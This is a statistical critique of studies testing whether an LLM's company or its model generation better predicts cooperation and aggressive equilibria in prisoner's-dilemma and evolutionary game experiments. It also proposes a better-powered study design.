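Provider explains none of the variance, but a company's previous model is a good predictor of its next one. Over the three upgrades, predictions based on the previous model are off by 0, 40 and 0 points, an average of 13, while predictions based on the rival company's model are off by 40 each time. Knowing the company's name would not help someone choosing a provider for the long term, but someone deciding whether last year's tests still apply could usually assume they do. A study should therefore report both the provider's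 share of the variance and the prediction errors.

Affonso uses a related measure, the silhouette score, on the text in which models explain their moves. A model's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance from other models of the same company and *b* is its average distance from other companies' models. A positive score means the model is closer to its own company's models. The score doesn't separate provider from generation, because it ignores release dates and treats a direct predecessor like any other model from the same company. It also measures how models write about their choices, which may differ from what they choose.

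### What counts as one observation?

Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs per condition all use strategies from the same model, so they don't amount to 500 observations about providers.

Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ignoring them can make an average look more precise than it is. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such test, the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) was 0.44 points when the calculation treated every question as independent and 1.34 points when it allowed for the shared passages. If the results in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

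MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the simplest case, known as the Moulton factor. If each cluster has *M* observations and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the true variance is larger than the ordinary formula implies by a factor of

1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*.

Suppose that the average model ends 40% of its runs in aggression, and that models vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The correlation between two runs of the same model is then about 0.09. With 500 runs of one model, this correlation makes the variance of the average about 48 times what it would be if the runs were independent. For a claim about models in general, those 500 runs therefore give only as much information as 10 or 11 runs, each from a different model. Even a million runs of the same model would give no more information than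 11 such runs.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in 22 benchmarks for AI agents. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmarks' reliability was at least 0.935 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the remaining uncertainty came from testing too few scaffolds.

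The method of Hardy and colleagues also applies to providers, with generations in place of scaffolds. Suppose companies' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the interaction between company and generation adds 15 points of variation in each generation. The table shows how reliably a study would rank companies by their long-run averages.

| Generations tested | Runs per model | Reliability |
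|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.31 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.57 |

Adding two more generations almost doubles the reliability here, while adding more runs barely improves it. The calculation assumes that every company's models come from the same generations, so any change that affects all companies equally cancels out of the comparison between them.

The number of companies matters too. The provider terms for three companies must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, leaving two degrees of freedom. If three companies average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a 95% confidence interval for the average of all such companies runs from about 3% to 77%.

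Standard corrections for clusters also become unreliable when there are few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can then find effects far more often than they should. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) reports rules of thumb ranging from 20 equal-sized clusters to 42. Affonso has seven companies, three with only one model, and avoids formal tests of provider because they would have too little power. The same problem appears in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, where sharing a company was associated with 2.2 points more agreement among 71 models and 2.1 points more among 20, but only the result from the larger set was statistically significant.

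Statistical methods designed for small numbers of clusters can help a little. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) describes a test that performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. Here the clusters would be companies, and the treated ones might be those that use a particular training method. With only three companies, one of them treated, there are three ways to assign the label, so a simple shuffling test would give a result at least as extreme by chance at least one time in three.

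Having only three companies is less of a problem if the aim is to compare Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, not to generalize to other companies. But even that comparison needs several models from each company, because with only one, the company's effect cannot be separated from the model's.

### A design that could answer the question

A study could test 36 models from six companies, with three generations per company and two tiers per generation. That gives five degrees of freedom for provider, two for generation, ten for their interaction, one for tier and 17 for the residual. The design also provides 24 upgrades for the prediction test. Three generations are the minimum because with only two, researchers can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

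The researchers should choose their matching rule before they see any results, since a different rule can reverse the answer. Release date is probably the best main rule, with version step and capability as checks. They should also record the exact version of every model, because a company can change what it supplies under the same name. They should fix the reasoning setting too, since Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort as two different models.

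For the evolutionary experiment, each model would write five separate libraries of strategies in each of the three prompt styles, so researchers can measure how much its results vary between libraries. One model would translate all the strategies into code, and a second would repeat a sample of the translations as a check.

Every library should play the same panel of opponents, as well as competing within its own population. Otherwise a model's aggressive strategies might seem weak only because its cooperative ones retaliate well. The same 36 models should also play move by move against that panel, so that the study measures both cooperation rates and equilibria.

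Using the same prompts and opponents makes the comparisons fairer and more precise. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are harder for both. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third. He advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to get steadier results, because this can change the behaviour being studied and even increase the variance.

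Five libraries per model are too few for standard error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a rare outcome, such as aggression in 2 out of 100 independent runs, the standard interval runs from about −1% to 5%, although a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 0.5% to 7%. For the libraries, researchers could use a statistical model that estimates the variation between libraries from all 36 LLMs together.

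The cost should be manageable. The design needs 40,500 strategies, or about 108,000 model requests if every strategy works on the first attempt. Affonso collected 826,990 decisions for $1,950, though writing a strategy takes more text than choosing a single move.

Retired models are a bigger obstacle. Companies withdraw old models, sometimes before researchers have thought of the right experiment, and no one can then generate another library of strategies from them. Saved strategies help, since an old model's programs can still play new opponents, and a new translator can work from the original English descriptions. Comparing a new model with published results for an old one is a poor substitute for testing both in the same study, because the two studies may differ in their translator, prompts or number of runs.

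Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep the model files. Researchers could run the whole design on several generations from companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and repeat it years later on exactly the same versions. Affonso tests models from all three companies, but only one or two from each, which is too few to track changes across generations. Results for these companies might not hold for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose main models are closed. For closed models, researchers need to collect several libraries while each model is still available, and publish the English strategies along with the code.

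## Does the evolutionary evidence favour provider over generation?

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that a population's equilibrium correlated more strongly with provider than with generation. The published results don't support that ranking. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have both an older and a newer model in the data. In balanced populations without noise, the two companies' models produce aggressive outcomes equally often on average, but OpenAI's newer model produces them far less often than its older one.

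### The experiment

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the 2025 experiment with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Zúñiga Bolívar treats Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4 Mini as the successor to ChatGPT-4o. Below, "older" refers to the models in the 2025 experiment and "newer" to these four.

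Each newer model wrote 75 strategies per prompt style for the game without noise and another 75 for the noisy version. The four models, three prompt styles and four starting populations made 48 conditions, and the Moran process ran 500 times in each.

Before the analysis, Zúñiga Bolívar stated four hypotheses:

1. Newer models keep or strengthen the cooperative bias of the older ones.
2. Better reasoning makes aggressive strategies more effective, so they earn nearly as much as cooperative ones.
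3. Providers differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Newer models, especially Claude, cope better with noise.

The paper reports the first and third as confirmed for the strategies tested, the second as partly supported, and the fourth as only suggestive. None of the four compares provider with generation, and the third could be true even if generation mattered far more than provider.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents.

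| Model | Prompt | 4:4:4 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance alone* | | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| | Prose | 5 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| | Refine | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| | Prose | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| | Refine | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
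| | Prose* | 13 | 28 | 37 | 60 |
| | Refine* | 18 | 34 | 52 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| | Prose | 12 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
| | Refine | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

The asterisks mark results affected by a correction. In the first version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Prose and Refine libraries held only 21 and 7 strategies because generation had stopped early. Zúñiga Bolívar generated full libraries, reran those conditions and reported that the verdicts on all four hypotheses stayed the same.

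But the corrected version gives conflicting figures for these conditions. For Refine from an 8:2:2 start, 62% of runs end in aggression according to the discussion, but 52% according to the table. The discussion also reports ten combinations of model and prompt in which cooperation was the most common winner from a balanced start, while the table shows nine. Some of the table's entries may predate the correction, so the calculations below either leave out the marked rows or test whether they could change the answer.

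The first hypothesis holds whichever count is right. Without noise, aggression won less often than chance in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, whether the population started balanced or with an aggressive majority. With noise, it won more often than chance in only three of the 12 combinations that started balanced and two of the 12 that started with an aggressive majority.

### The case for provider

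The best evidence for provider comes from Anthropic's models. From a balanced start with the Default prompt and no noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs ended 4% aggressive, 49% cooperative and 47% neutral. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 2%, 49% and 49%. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that Anthropic's models have a stable strategic disposition, perhaps because the company trains them towards similar goals. Both models also average 33% aggressive endings across all 12 combinations of prompt and starting population.

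The payoffs under the Default prompt also look similar. The paper introduces an Index of Differential Capabilities, which divides the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones. Each average gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive Default strategies earn 1.02, 1.08 and 1.07 points a round against these opponents respectively, an average of 1.06. Its cooperative strategies earn 1.07, 3.00 and 2.90, an average of 2.32. The index is therefore 0.45.

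In the next table, the values for the older models come from applying the same formula to the payoffs that Willis and colleagues published.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.76* | 0.84* |

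Under the Default prompt, Anthropic's index stayed at 0.60 while OpenAI's fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Anthropic's index changed more under the Prose and Refine prompts. The results for those two prompts also give little support to the second hypothesis, since aggression did not generally become more profitable in the newer models. But Refine raised the index above its Default value in every model.

Zúñiga Bolívar warns that the association between provider and behaviour doesn't show that a company's training causes the difference, because each company's model also translated its own strategies into code. Two further warnings are that the results depend on a single library of strategies per model and prompt, and that the two Google models sometimes differ from each other more than models from different companies do. Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless advises people who deploy these systems that provider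 choice is "strongly predictive" of how a population will behave.

### Comparing models under the same conditions

To illustrate the gap between providers, the paper contrasts 77% aggressive endings for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 70% cooperative endings for GPT-5.4 Mini. The first figure comes from runs with the Prose prompt, an aggressive majority and noise, and the second from runs with the Refine prompt, a balanced population and no noise. Under the first conditions, 66% of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs ended in aggression. Under the second, 47% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs ended in cooperation. The models still differ by 11 and 23 percentage points, but these gaps are much smaller than the original contrast suggests.

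With the prompt, starting population and noise held fixed, OpenAI's lineage changed more in one condition than newer models from different companies ever differ. This contradicts Zúñiga Bolívar's claim that the gap between providers is larger than any change within a company's lineage. OpenAI's rate of aggressive endings fell by 44 points, from 66% for ChatGPT-4o to 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The largest difference between newer models from different companies is 33 points, between Gemini 2.5 Flash (65%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32%) with the Prose prompt and an 8:2:2 starting population. That maximum rises to 34 if the discussion's figure of 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is used.

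The formal tests are fairer because they all use the Default prompt, a balanced start and no noise. For each pair of newer models, they test whether chance variation between runs could explain the difference in aggressive endings. Three of the six differences are statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. All three involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ended in aggression in 14% of runs, compared with about 2% for each of the others.

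One of those three differences is therefore between two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini come from three different companies but did not differ significantly from one another. If the provider mattered most, we would expect the two Google models to behave alike and the models from different companies to differ.

The same numbers weaken the evidence from Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's split of 2% aggressive, 49% cooperative and 49% neutral is close to its predecessor's, but even closer to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2%, 49% and 48%. Most models almost never end in aggression in this condition, so nearly any two will look alike, and the results can't show whether the two Claude models match because Anthropic trained both.

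### What changed between generations

Populations that start with an aggressive majority have more room to differ. The table shows the share of aggressive endings from 8:2:2 without noise.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o → GPT-5.4 Mini | Range across the four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36% → 12% | 66% → 22% | 12–36% |
| Prose | 41% → 32% | 35% → 46% | 32–65% |
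| Refine | 50% → 59% | 49% → 28% | 28–59% |

Under the Default prompt, both companies' newer models ended in aggression about a third as often as their predecessors. OpenAI's rate fell by 44 points, which is nearly twice the full range across the newer models and far too large to be random variation between runs. Anthropic's rate fell by 24 points, which equals that range, even though its models looked stable from a balanced start.

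The payoffs explain both falls. When most agents are aggressive, most matches are against aggressive opponents, so a cooperative agent's prospects depend mainly on what each attitude earns against them. The table gives points per round under the Default prompt. The expected share in the table comes from putting each model's payoffs into the earlier formula for the chance of a takeover, again counting cooperative and neutral strategies as one group.

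| Model | Aggressive earns against aggressive | Cooperative earns against aggressive | Expected aggressive endings from 8:2:2 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.81 | 1.55 | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | about 20% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.41 | 36% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.89 | about 13% | 12% |

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 30% of their moves, which kept an aggressive population fairly productive, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so in less than 1%. At 8:2:2, an aggressive agent using GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies had an expected fitness of 11.4, compared with 17.4 for a cooperative agent. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, both had an expected fitness of 21.4.

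Zúñiga Bolívar describes GPT-5.4 Mini as the most cooperative of the four newer models. However, its share of aggressive endings under the Default prompt is low because its aggressive strategies defect so consistently that they do badly even against each other, not because the model is more cooperative. When aggression takes over, the final population earns 1.02 points a round, compared with 1.81 for an aggressive ChatGPT-4o population.

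Claude's fall has another cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive and cooperative strategies meet, each cooperates in about 30% of its moves and earns about 1.89 points a round. This is possible only if they almost never cooperate in the same round. In about 59% of rounds, one cooperates while the other defects, and each is exploited about equally often.

Tit for Tat produces this pattern against a strategy that opens with defection and then copies its opponent's last move. Each player copies the other's previous move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points. Two copies of the defect-first strategy never cooperate, which would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earn exactly 1.00 with each other. Cooperative agents can therefore earn a fair amount when most agents are aggressive, while the aggressive agents earn little from each other.

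The two Claude models have the same payoff index despite these differences because the index weights all three kinds of opponent equally. But in the 8:2:2 population, eight of a cooperative agent's 11 opponents are aggressive, so models with similar indices may not have similar equilibria.

### Testing the two labels

Anthropic and OpenAI form a small, balanced comparison, with one older and one newer model from each company. The table gives the share of aggressive endings when starting from 4:4:4 without noise, averaged over the three prompt styles.

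| | Older | Newer | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 11.3% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| **OpenAI** | 15.3% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| **Batch average** | 13.3% | 8.0% | |

Provider explains none of the variation between these four models. The difference between batches accounts for 64%, and the other 36% is interaction between provider and batch, because OpenAI's share fell by 9.3 points and Anthropic's by only 1.3. With only one model per provider in each batch, the interaction could also be a quirk of a single release. The averages don't establish a general generation effect, but they contradict the claim that provider is the stronger correlate.

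Adding Google gives six models from three companies. An F-test compares the variation between company averages with the variation among models from the same company, and F is typically near 1 when company makes no difference. For the same balanced, noiseless condition, the table's figures give an F of 0.98 and a p-value of about 0.47, so a result at least this strong would occur nearly half the time even if company made no difference. Company accounts for 39% of the variation, close to the 40% that randomly shuffled labels would account for on average.

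The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are uncertain, but more accurate ones would not make the evidence support the claim. Whatever that model's true average, F could not exceed about 2.1 and the p-value could not fall below about 0.27, because OpenAI's two models differ too much from each other.

Provider looks like a somewhat better predictor when results are averaged over all 12 combinations of prompt and starting population (F = 2.5, p = 0.23). The most favourable value for Gemini 3.1 Pro would lower the p-value to about 0.08. But the difference between providers comes almost entirely from Google, whose average rate of aggressive endings is higher than that of Anthropic's two models (33.0%) or OpenAI's (33.6%). There is no older Google model to show whether Google's earlier releases had the same tendency.

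The prediction test compares a newer model with its predecessor and with its rivals. The table shows the average difference in aggressive endings across conditions, in percentage points. The last column averages the three pairings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessor | GPT-5.4 Mini and its predecessor | Newer models from different companies |
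|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 13.5 | 16.3 | 5.2 |
| Prose | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Refine | 6.5 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| All three | 9.3 | 11.1 | 10.1 |

Overall, provider and generation are about equally useful predictors. Predicting a newer model's result from its predecessor gives an average error of 10.2 points, while predicting it from another company's newer model gives 10.1. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro at the table's values lowers the second figure to 9.5. Google's two models differ by an average of 10.2 points, so they aren't noticeably more alike than models from different companies.

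The answer depends heavily on the prompt. Under the Default prompt, newer models from rival companies resemble each other much more closely than they resemble their own predecessors, which favours generation. Under the Prose and Refine prompts, newer models are closer to their predecessors than to their rivals, which favours provider.

Ignoring both company and generation gives better predictions still. The average of the other four models, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, misses Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by 8.0 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 7.2. An average has an advantage over any single model because individual quirks partly cancel out, but in these data it was still a better guide than the company's previous release.

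Zúñiga Bolívar measures noise sensitivity as how far the share of cooperative endings falls when noise is added to a balanced population. Between the older and newer models, Anthropic's average sensitivity fell from 13 percentage points to 6, while OpenAI's rose from 6 to 15. Zúñiga Bolívar declines to claim that Claude improved. A cautious estimate of the uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.4, partly because the older result comes from far fewer runs. OpenAI's change is only slightly larger, and most of GPT-5.4 Mini's sensitivity comes from a 28-point fall under Refine.

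### How much the prompt matters

In runs without noise starting from 8:2:2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in aggression 12% of the time under the Default prompt and 59% under Refine. Changing only the prompt made a 47-point difference, which is larger than OpenAI's 44-point change between generations and any gap between newer models under the same prompt.

Other models respond differently to the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from 24% under Default to 65% under Prose and 56% under Refine. GPT-5.4 Mini peaks at 46% under Prose and falls to 28% under Refine. The average for these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 19% under Default and 48% under each of the other prompts. The three models' averages across prompts differ less, ranging from 32% to 48%.

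For Claude Sonnet 4.6, refinement makes the aggressive strategies much less aggressive. Its cooperative strategies have a cooperation rate 56 percentage points higher than its aggressive ones under Default, but 16 points higher under Refine. The aggressive strategies' payoff against each other rises from 1.00 to 2.43 a round with refinement. At 8:2:2, the expected fitness of cooperative and aggressive agents is 24.1 and 14.5 under Default, and 31.0 and 28.0 under Refine. Selection against aggression is therefore weaker under Refine, and the result is closer to the 67% expected by chance.

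An aggressive equilibrium shows which instruction the surviving agents received, but not how badly they treat each other. Suppose that neutral strategies earn about as much with each other as cooperative strategies earn with neutral ones. Averaged over all outcomes, agents in Claude Sonnet 4.6's final populations would then earn about 2.75 points each per round under Default and 2.65 under Refine. A 47-percentage-point increase in aggressive endings would therefore lower their average payoff by only about a tenth of a point per round. A study comparing providers by the share of aggressive endings should also report what the final populations earn.

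### Differences between the two experiments

A more basic problem with the comparison across generations is that Zúñiga Bolívar changed not only the models but also the translator that turns their strategies into code, replacing ChatGPT-4o with each provider's own model. If the translator gets one condition wrong, an instruction to punish a defection and then return to cooperation can become a program that never cooperates again. A translator might also simplify a complicated aggressive strategy into one that always defects. The low payoffs of GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies could therefore come from the strategies themselves, from how the model coded them, or from both.

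The change also affects comparisons between companies. Among the newer models, the provider determines whose model wrote the code, so a difference in programming would look like a provider effect. Between the older and newer models, the model translating strategies into code changed along with the models writing the strategies, so the effect of the new translator could look like a generation effect. The English strategies from both experiments are public, so one model could translate all of them with fairly little effort.

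The two experiments also handled faulty programs differently. Willis and colleagues repaired some by hand, while Zúñiga Bolívar replaced every strategy whose code failed to run. Replacing them all would favour simple strategies if complicated ones fail more often, though neither paper tests whether it did.

The difference in run counts matters less. The older models had fewer runs, so chance adds more to the gap between a successor and its predecessor than to the gap between two newer models. The prediction test therefore slightly understates how well a predecessor predicts its successor, but this effect is too small to explain OpenAI's large shift under Default.

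Tier is harder to rule out, because GPT-5.4 Mini is both newer than ChatGPT-4o and in a smaller tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also differ in both version and tier, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the difference between them. It includes no older Google model, so Google adds nothing to the comparison between successors and predecessors.

Differences in translation are less of a concern in *Not a Monolith*, the later study of four Chinese companies, because Zúñiga Bolívar used a single translator. Under the Default prompt, from a balanced start without noise, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences are statistically significant.

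As a check, a second model retranslated eight of the 75 strategies in each library. DeepSeek's share of aggressive endings under Default rose from 9% to 13%, while the other 11 combinations of model and prompt changed by two percentage points or less. This suggests that the aggressive results don't depend much on the translator. The check is limited because it left about 90% of the code unchanged and covered only balanced populations without noise.

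Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that cooperative disposition is set by the individual company, not by whether the company is Chinese or Western. But the study tests only one model per company, so it can't show that the company sets the disposition. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. Google's two models, at 2% and 14% in the same condition, are further apart than the four Chinese companies' models, although the strategies of Google's two models did not go through the same translator.

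Some differences between the Chinese models persist across prompts. Starting from 8:2:2 without noise, GLM-5.1 had the highest share of aggressive endings under all three prompts (45% under Default, 70% under Prose and 55% under Refine). Kimi K2.5 had the lowest share under Default (17%) but the second highest under Prose (57%). Testing another Zhipu model would show whether the high share is common to the company's models or specific to GLM-5.1.

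## Does provider predict how often models cooperate in direct play?

In April 2026, Affonso published a study of 25 models from seven companies, far more than in the evolutionary experiments. It measures cooperation rates in move-by-move play, not equilibria. The results only partly support Affonso's claim that provider is the dominant predictor. Anthropic's larger models cooperate more than any other company's, but among the other six companies' models, provider explains less of the variation than randomly shuffled labels would on average.

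### The experiment

The models played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems as well as social dilemmas. They completed 51,906 trials, each a full match that usually lasted ten rounds. In coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices, the models behaved similarly. In the ten games that Affonso classifies as cooperation games, their average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

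Affonso labels the two options with letters drawn from six pairs and shuffles their order every round, so that a bias toward one letter or toward the first option isn't mistaken for cooperation. The models get no system prompt, so the rates describe their behavior without the standing instructions about their role that a business would normally add.

The ten cooperation games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then split equally. Some of the ten are poor examples of a social dilemma. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, so the better choice depends on what the others do. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points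 a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, but their cooperation rate is only 50%.

Affonso tested the models in two groups. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as Tit for Tat, with five trials for each game and pairing. Nine larger models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed programs, once per game and program. These nine models account for 3,937 of the 51,906 trials, so their cooperation rates are less certain. GPT-5 Mini's rate, based on 414 trials of the cooperation games, has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3% to 7.4%, while GPT-5.4's, based on 80 trials, has an interval of 39.8% to 57.0%.

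### Cooperation by lineage and tier

The table shows the cooperation rates of the three companies with the most models.

| Lineage | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1% → GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3% → GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% → GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7% → GPT-5.3 23.0% → GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3% → Gemini 2.5 28.5% → Gemini 3 56.8% |
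| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2% → Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0% → Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4% → Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, which barely changed their cooperation rates (39.3% and 26.5%). The models from the other four companies ranged from 19.9% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B to 49.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

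Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, a drop of 44 percentage points. Affonso describes OpenAI's cooperation as falling to 1.5%, but that figure is for GPT-5 Nano. Between the two Mini models, the defection rate rose from about 50% to 94%, which is slightly less than double. Affonso writes that a firm making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but the figure of 33 appears to be GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's.

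Cooperation didn't decline across OpenAI's full-size models the way it did across the smaller ones. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference, reaching 48.4%. This doesn't mean that the decline in the Mini lineage has reversed, because GPT-5.4 is a different class of product. Its price per input token is ten times that of GPT-5 Mini, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5.4*. Affonso didn't test GPT-5.4 Mini, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as the most cooperative of four models in the evolutionary experiment.

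Reasoning may also contribute to the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.4 does no extended reasoning unless the user turns it on. GPT-5 Mini's reasoning is also adjustable, and OpenAI's benchmark comparison lists "high" as its top setting. Affonso lists both as non-thinking models but doesn't give a reasoning setting for either. If GPT-5 Mini reasoned before each move and GPT-5.4 didn't, the two rates differ for a reason unrelated to generation.

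Google's models cooperated at widely different rates, which also depended on the lineage. Its Flash models became more cooperative with each new version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate was 20.5 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The rates for Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models changed by less than 2 points.

Which company looks most cooperative depends on model size. Among the newest small models in the study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the highest cooperation rate at 56.8%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 39.8% and GPT-5 Mini at 6.3%. Among the newest larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads at 70.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35.7%.

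### Is provider the dominant predictor?

Affonso doesn't fit a statistical model in which provider and generation compete to explain the cooperation rates. The supplement reports each company's average and range, and Affonso tests for trends over time within each company. Anthropic's average is 55.2%, Google's 32.2% and OpenAI's 28.3%. (Averaging the published rates of each company's models gives 60.2%, 35.3% and 29.6%, which are all higher but in the same order.)

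The 25 published rates are enough to calculate how much of their variation lies between companies. The last column of the table gives the share expected by chance, calculated by shuffling the company names.

| Models compared | Number of models | Share explained by provider | Share from shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies | 25 | 40% | 25% |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 20 | 36% | 11% |
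| All companies except Anthropic | 19 | 11% | 28% |
| Google and OpenAI | 14 | 2% | 8% |
| The 16 mostly cheaper models | 16 | 26% | 40% |
| The nine frontier models | 9 | 69% | 25% |

Provider explains 40% of the variation in cooperation rates among all 25 models, slightly more than expected by chance (p = 0.12, F-test). There is some evidence that the three largest companies differ (p = 0.02), but it depends on Anthropic. Without Anthropic's six models, provider explains 11% of the variation, well below the 28% expected if the provider names were shuffled. Among Google and OpenAI models alone, provider explains almost none of the variation.

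Anthropic stands out only among the frontier models. Its four larger models all cooperate about 70% of the time, compared with averages of 42% for OpenAI's three frontier models and 46% for Google's two. Among the 16 mostly cheaper models, the cooperation rate of Anthropic's Haiku is not unusual, and provider explains less of the variation in cooperation than shuffled provider names would.

Whether Affonso classed a model as frontier predicts cooperation nearly as well as provider does, even though that label has only two categories. It accounts for 36% of the variation, compared with 4% expected by chance. Frontier models averaged 55% cooperation and the others 30%. It is hard to call provider dominant on these numbers, though the two groups also faced different opponents, which accounts for part of the gap.

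Anthropic's consistency also rests on very few upgrades. All six of its models belong to versions 4.5 and 4.6, so each lineage has at most one upgrade. OpenAI's models run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, and Google's from Gemini 2.0 to 3.1. Anthropic's two upgrades were steadier than any of OpenAI's or Google's, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI's Mini lineage also changed fairly little at one upgrade, from 50.3% to 38.5%, before falling another 32 points at the next.

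### OpenAI and Google changed places

Companies can differ greatly at any one time even if knowing the company doesn't help predict cooperation over several years. OpenAI and Google are the only companies in the study with enough older and newer models to test this. The next table shows their average cooperation rates, counting the GPT-4 and Gemini 2 series as older and the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 series as newer. Splitting the models by release date would give the same groups.

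| | Older | Newer | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 39.4% | 19.8% | 29.6% |
| **Google** | 21.1% | 49.6% | 35.3% |
| **Average of all models** | 31.6% | 32.6% | |

Among older models, OpenAI's cooperate nearly twice as often as Google's, but among newer models, Google's cooperate two and a half times as often as OpenAI's.

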